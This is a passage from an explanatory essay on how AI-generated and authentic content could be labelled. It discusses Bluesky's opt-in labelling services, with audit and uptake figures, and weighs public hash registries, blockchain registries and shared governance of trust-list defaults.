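Bluesky, a social network with 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, separates labelling posts from deciding whether to show them. Anyone can run a labelling service, which reads the public stream of posts and attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude". The reader's app fetches labels from the services the reader has chosen. Depending on the reader's settings, it hides a labelled post, puts a warning in front of it or adds a badge.

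A service could label AI content this way by reading Content Credentials or running an open classifier. It would struggle to check every picture for a SynthID watermark, because Google and OpenAI limit the number of checks. If the service wrongly labelled the Ghent photograph as AI-generated, only people who had chosen that service would see the error, whereas a mistake by Meta can affect every reader on Instagram.

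Bluesky turns on some labelling services without users choosing them. Its own moderation service is built into its app and turned on for every user, according to its documentation. People have to find and subscribe to other services, but *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes five exceptions that Bluesky runs for particular countries. These turn on automatically when someone connects from Germany, India, Turkey, Russia or Brazil, and users cannot change the services' settings. The five services had applied only 115 labels in total.

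The same audit shows an advantage of open labels. Bluesky publishes every label, so outside researchers did not need permission to measure how well the default service works. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, the service had labelled only 22% of those they considered harmful. Nobody outside Meta can run the same test on Instagram's AI labels, because Meta does not publish a complete record of them.

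Subscriptions to labelling services are private, so outsiders cannot count how many people use the alternatives. Blocklists, which people on Bluesky share to block many accounts at once, give a rough idea. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 34 million users, found that about 2.5% subscribed to a community blocklist and 0.043% managed one. People may want labels more than blocklists, but these numbers suggest that few will look for an alternative to the default.

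Labeling services also have little funding. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* offered $10,000 in total, enough to give 20 services $500 each, and had stopped taking applications by 2025. A volunteer might label a few topics, but a service that ran a good classifier on millions of posts would have continuing computing costs. It would also need people to handle complaints, and a hostile group could overwhelm a small team with false reports.

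Labels appear only in apps that fetch them. If Instagram did not support outside labelling services, its users could not choose one, however accurate it was. If Bluesky's own app stopped supporting these services, other apps could still show the labels, but most users would have to switch apps to see them.

### Public registries of content hashes

AI companies and camera makers could publish a hash of every file they produce. To check a photograph, a reader's program would compute the photograph's hash and look for a match among the published ones. This needs no secret key, and the reader doesn't have to upload the photograph.

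The value of a match depends on who can add entries to the registry. If anyone can, a match shows only that somebody had the file by a certain date. A stranger could register the town hall photograph before the publishers in Ghent do and then claim it as their own. If only approved companies can add entries, the registry needs a trust list, and someone has to choose which companies are on it.

Editing causes more trouble, because the photograph's hash changes when the mailing service shrinks it, and the lookup fails. A fingerprint of what the picture shows would survive resizing, but attackers could fool it, as researchers did with Apple's NeuralHash. This design has no such fingerprint for text, so changing one comma would prevent a match.

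A blockchain version would keep copies of the registry on many computers and add an entry only when enough of them agree. No single operator could secretly delete or backdate an entry. But an attacker could create thousands of false participants to influence which entries are added. Blockchains discourage this by requiring participants to use computing power or put money at risk.

Even so, Nottingham warns, people still have to agree on changes and write the shared software. The blockchain Ethereum reduced its environmental impact only through a coordinated effort by its community. A blockchain also can't verify that an entry was true when somebody added it. If a fraudster registers a fake as a genuine photograph, the blockchain will preserve the false entry.

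Storage needs could also concentrate control. Companies recently added SynthID watermarks to nearly 570 million files a day. A registry that stored a 32-byte hash, a common size, for each of those files would grow by about 18 gigabytes a day, or more than six terabytes a year, before any names, dates or signatures. Google could store that easily, but a blockchain in which every participant kept a full copy would lose many of its volunteers.

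Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not use a public hash registry for their checks. C2PA's closest equivalent is the online store for lost credentials, but each store depends on its operator. A registry could work without browser support for someone who already has a reason to look, such as a lawyer who needs to show that a file existed before a certain date. But someone scrolling through a news feed would not look up each picture.

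### Who sets the defaults

Defaults matter less to people who check content as part of their work. A newsroom can install IPTC's list and a university can contact three holders of a key, even if no browser supports either. Ordinary readers mostly rely on what their apps show them, so the companies that make those apps would keep much of their power under all of these designs.

One remedy is to give other people a say in the default. Nottingham gives two examples from the web. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, includes representatives of users, governments and network operators. The CA/Browser Forum brings together browser makers and certificate issuers. C2PA could similarly give small publishers and readers' groups seats on its steering committee, though Nottingham warns that such a body can come under the control of the interests it is meant to govern.

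A law like California's, which will make large platforms show provenance data, could also require them to let users add a trust list or a labelling service, which a voluntary standard cannot do. Judging by Bluesky, few people would use the option, but a rejected publisher or an unhappy reader would have an alternative.

Checking programs could include several independent lists by default, which would help users who never open the settings. A local newspaper association's list would then reach readers who had never heard of it. A small publisher would need to be on only one accepted list, but program makers would still choose which lists to include, so that list would need approval from the maker of every major program.
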